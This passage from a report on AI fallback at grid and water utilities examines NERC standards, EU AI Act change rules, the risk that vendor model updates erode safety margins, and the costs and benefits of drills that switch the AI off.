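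Violations are graded by severity. A company that has verified 95% of its operators on all their tasks has committed a moderate violation of the training standard, and one that has verified fewer than 70% has committed a severe one. Federal law allows penalties of up to about $1.58 million per violation per day, as adjusted for inflation in 2025. Actual penalties are usually far smaller, and many minor violations result in no penalty. In 2019 NERC proposed a $10 million penalty for a company with 127 violations of the cyber security standards, or about $79,000 per violation.

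Companies are also supposed to report their own violations. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), from one of the regional bodies, reminds them to report any new violation immediately. Self-reporting could discourage demanding drills. If a company's yearly test showed that it needed two hours and twenty minutes to move to its backup centre, it might have to report a violation of the two-hour limit. A manager who wanted to avoid that could schedule the test for a quiet morning and bring in extra staff.

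The incentive is different for AI. No NERC standard expressly requires a drill without AI tools, so a company that held one and did badly would often have no violation to report. It could therefore make the drill realistic with less risk. In its letter, ReliabilityFirst also announces a new guide on how auditors assess a company's internal controls, meaning the company's own ways of finding and preventing problems. Auditors could ask about AI fallback in these assessments, even where they could not penalise a company for its answer.

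The main regimes check the following:

| Regime | Plan | Test | Maintained ability without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | None required for running without AI | None | Not checked |
| EOP-008, backup control centres | Required | Every year, for two hours | Not checked if the backup runs the same AI |
| EOP-005, restoring the grid | Required | Blackstart stations at least every three years | Partly, if the start-up needs no AI |
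| PER-005, training | Training programme required | Each operator at least once per task | Only if the company lists the task |
| Multinational guidance | Recommended | Up to the operator | Nobody enforces it |

### When the vendor changes the model

A successful drill is evidence only about the plant on the day of the drill. Vendors can change an AI system the next morning, sometimes without the utility noticing. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post from Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, describes three ways a system can change. A vendor turns on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years ago, an employee connects an approved tool to new data, or a model update shifts the recommendations on an operator's screen. Any of these can happen without going through the utility's process for approving changes.

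NERC's CIP-010 standard governs changes to the more important grid computer systems. Companies must record a baseline for each one, which covers its operating system or firmware, installed software and versions, custom software, open network ports and security patches. Someone must authorise any change to that baseline and verify that the security controls still work. For the most critical systems, the company must also test the change before making it. Whether a new model triggers these duties depends on where it runs and how the vendor delivers it:

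| Vendor's change | Does it change the baseline? |
| --- | --- |
| New software version with a retrained model inside, installed on a covered system | Yes |
| New model file loaded into the same software version | Unclear; it depends on whether the company records the model as software |
| Retrained model on the vendor's cloud servers | No, if the covered systems stay the same |
| Same model with new instructions or a new data source | Often no |

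Even a clear "yes" gives limited protection, because CIP-010 tests concern cyber security. The company has to check that the update has not opened a port or disabled a password rule, but not whether the new model recommends worse schedules in a storm. A utility can therefore comply fully and still give its operators less reliable advice.

The AI Act comes closer to regulating the model's behaviour, because it requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. However, changes to a system that keeps learning after its sale do not count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. The utility also has no duty to repeat its drill when the provider has to repeat its assessment.

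A fallback that works without AI can still depend on which version of the AI system it replaces, because that system determines the condition of the plant when people take over. Suppose a model keeps a town's reservoir at least 80% full, which leaves at least 4 million litres, or 9.6 hours of supply at the rate used earlier. In a drill, crews need seven hours to get all the pumps running by hand, so the town keeps its water. The vendor then retrains the model to save on electricity, and the new version lets the reservoir fall to 50% before the cheap night rate begins. That leaves 2.5 million litres, or six hours of supply, so the same crews following the same procedure would finish an hour after the water ran out.

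Nobody in this example has made a mistake, and the new model may be better by every measure the vendor uses. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors tell customers when they find signs that an AI system can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, but this vendor would have no such signs to report.

The utility needs a contract that requires notice of every change to the model, and a short list of margins to check each time, such as the lowest reservoir level, the spare capacity on each line and the reserve held overnight. If the margins are unchanged, the old drill is probably still valid. If they have shrunk, the utility can stop the model from going below the old margins or find a faster way to take over. Setting these minimums in the conventional controller would be safer than setting them in the AI software, where the next update could remove them.

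### Whether to switch the AI off for practice

Operators have good reasons to resist drills on a live plant. Drills take staff away from other work, and the plant usually runs less efficiently without the AI system. Drills can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 began during a test of a fallback, in which a turbine that was slowing down was supposed to power the cooling pumps until the backup generators started. Airlines now practise engine failures in simulators partly because practising them in real aircraft killed crews.

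Cost alone is a weaker objection to drills. Suppose a yearly drill costs a water company €50,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €5 million of damage, for a total expected cost of €55,000. Suppose also that the company has a 5% chance each year of losing its AI system for several days, and that a failed fallback would then cost €10 million. If drills cut the chance of the fallback failing from 40% to 15%, they would save an expected €125,000 a year. They would be worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of losing the AI system was above 2.2%.

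A company that has never held a drill cannot know whether its fallback would fail 40% of the time or 4%. If the true figure were 4%, drills could save at most €20,000 a year in this example and would not pay for themselves. An opponent of drills has to assume that the untested fallback is already good. The Portuguese blackstart stations that failed at their first attempts in 2025 are a reason to doubt this.

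A single successful drill doesn't show that a fallback is reliable. A fallback that fails half the time still has a one in eight chance of passing three drills in a row. Drills are mainly valuable for revealing faults that staff can then fix, such as a seized valve or an outdated dosing chart.

The company can also get much of the benefit of a full live drill without the risk. Once a shift, before looking at the AI system's figure, the operator could write down the dose she would choose. This would give more than 1,000 comparisons a year, take a few minutes each time and put no one's water at risk. It would show whether she can still choose a dose, but not whether the pump accepts it. A technician could test the pump by running one small site by hand for a day in dry weather, with the AI system ready to resume and an independent chlorine monitor set to close the outlet.

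Switching the AI system off across several sites at once would make sense only after that, and it is the only way to find out whether there are enough people to run the sites without it. Where a live test is too dangerous at any scale, as with the battery controller that acts every four seconds, engineers should test the conventional replacement on a simulator and on a single battery disconnected from the grid.

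Recording the conditions of a drill is as important as recording the result. The next manager can judge how far to rely on the fallback if the entry reads "Twelve sites by hand for 24 hours, dry weather, model version 7, two crews." If the river is in flood, the vendor has moved to version 9 and one of the crews has left, she knows that nobody has tested the fallback under those conditions.
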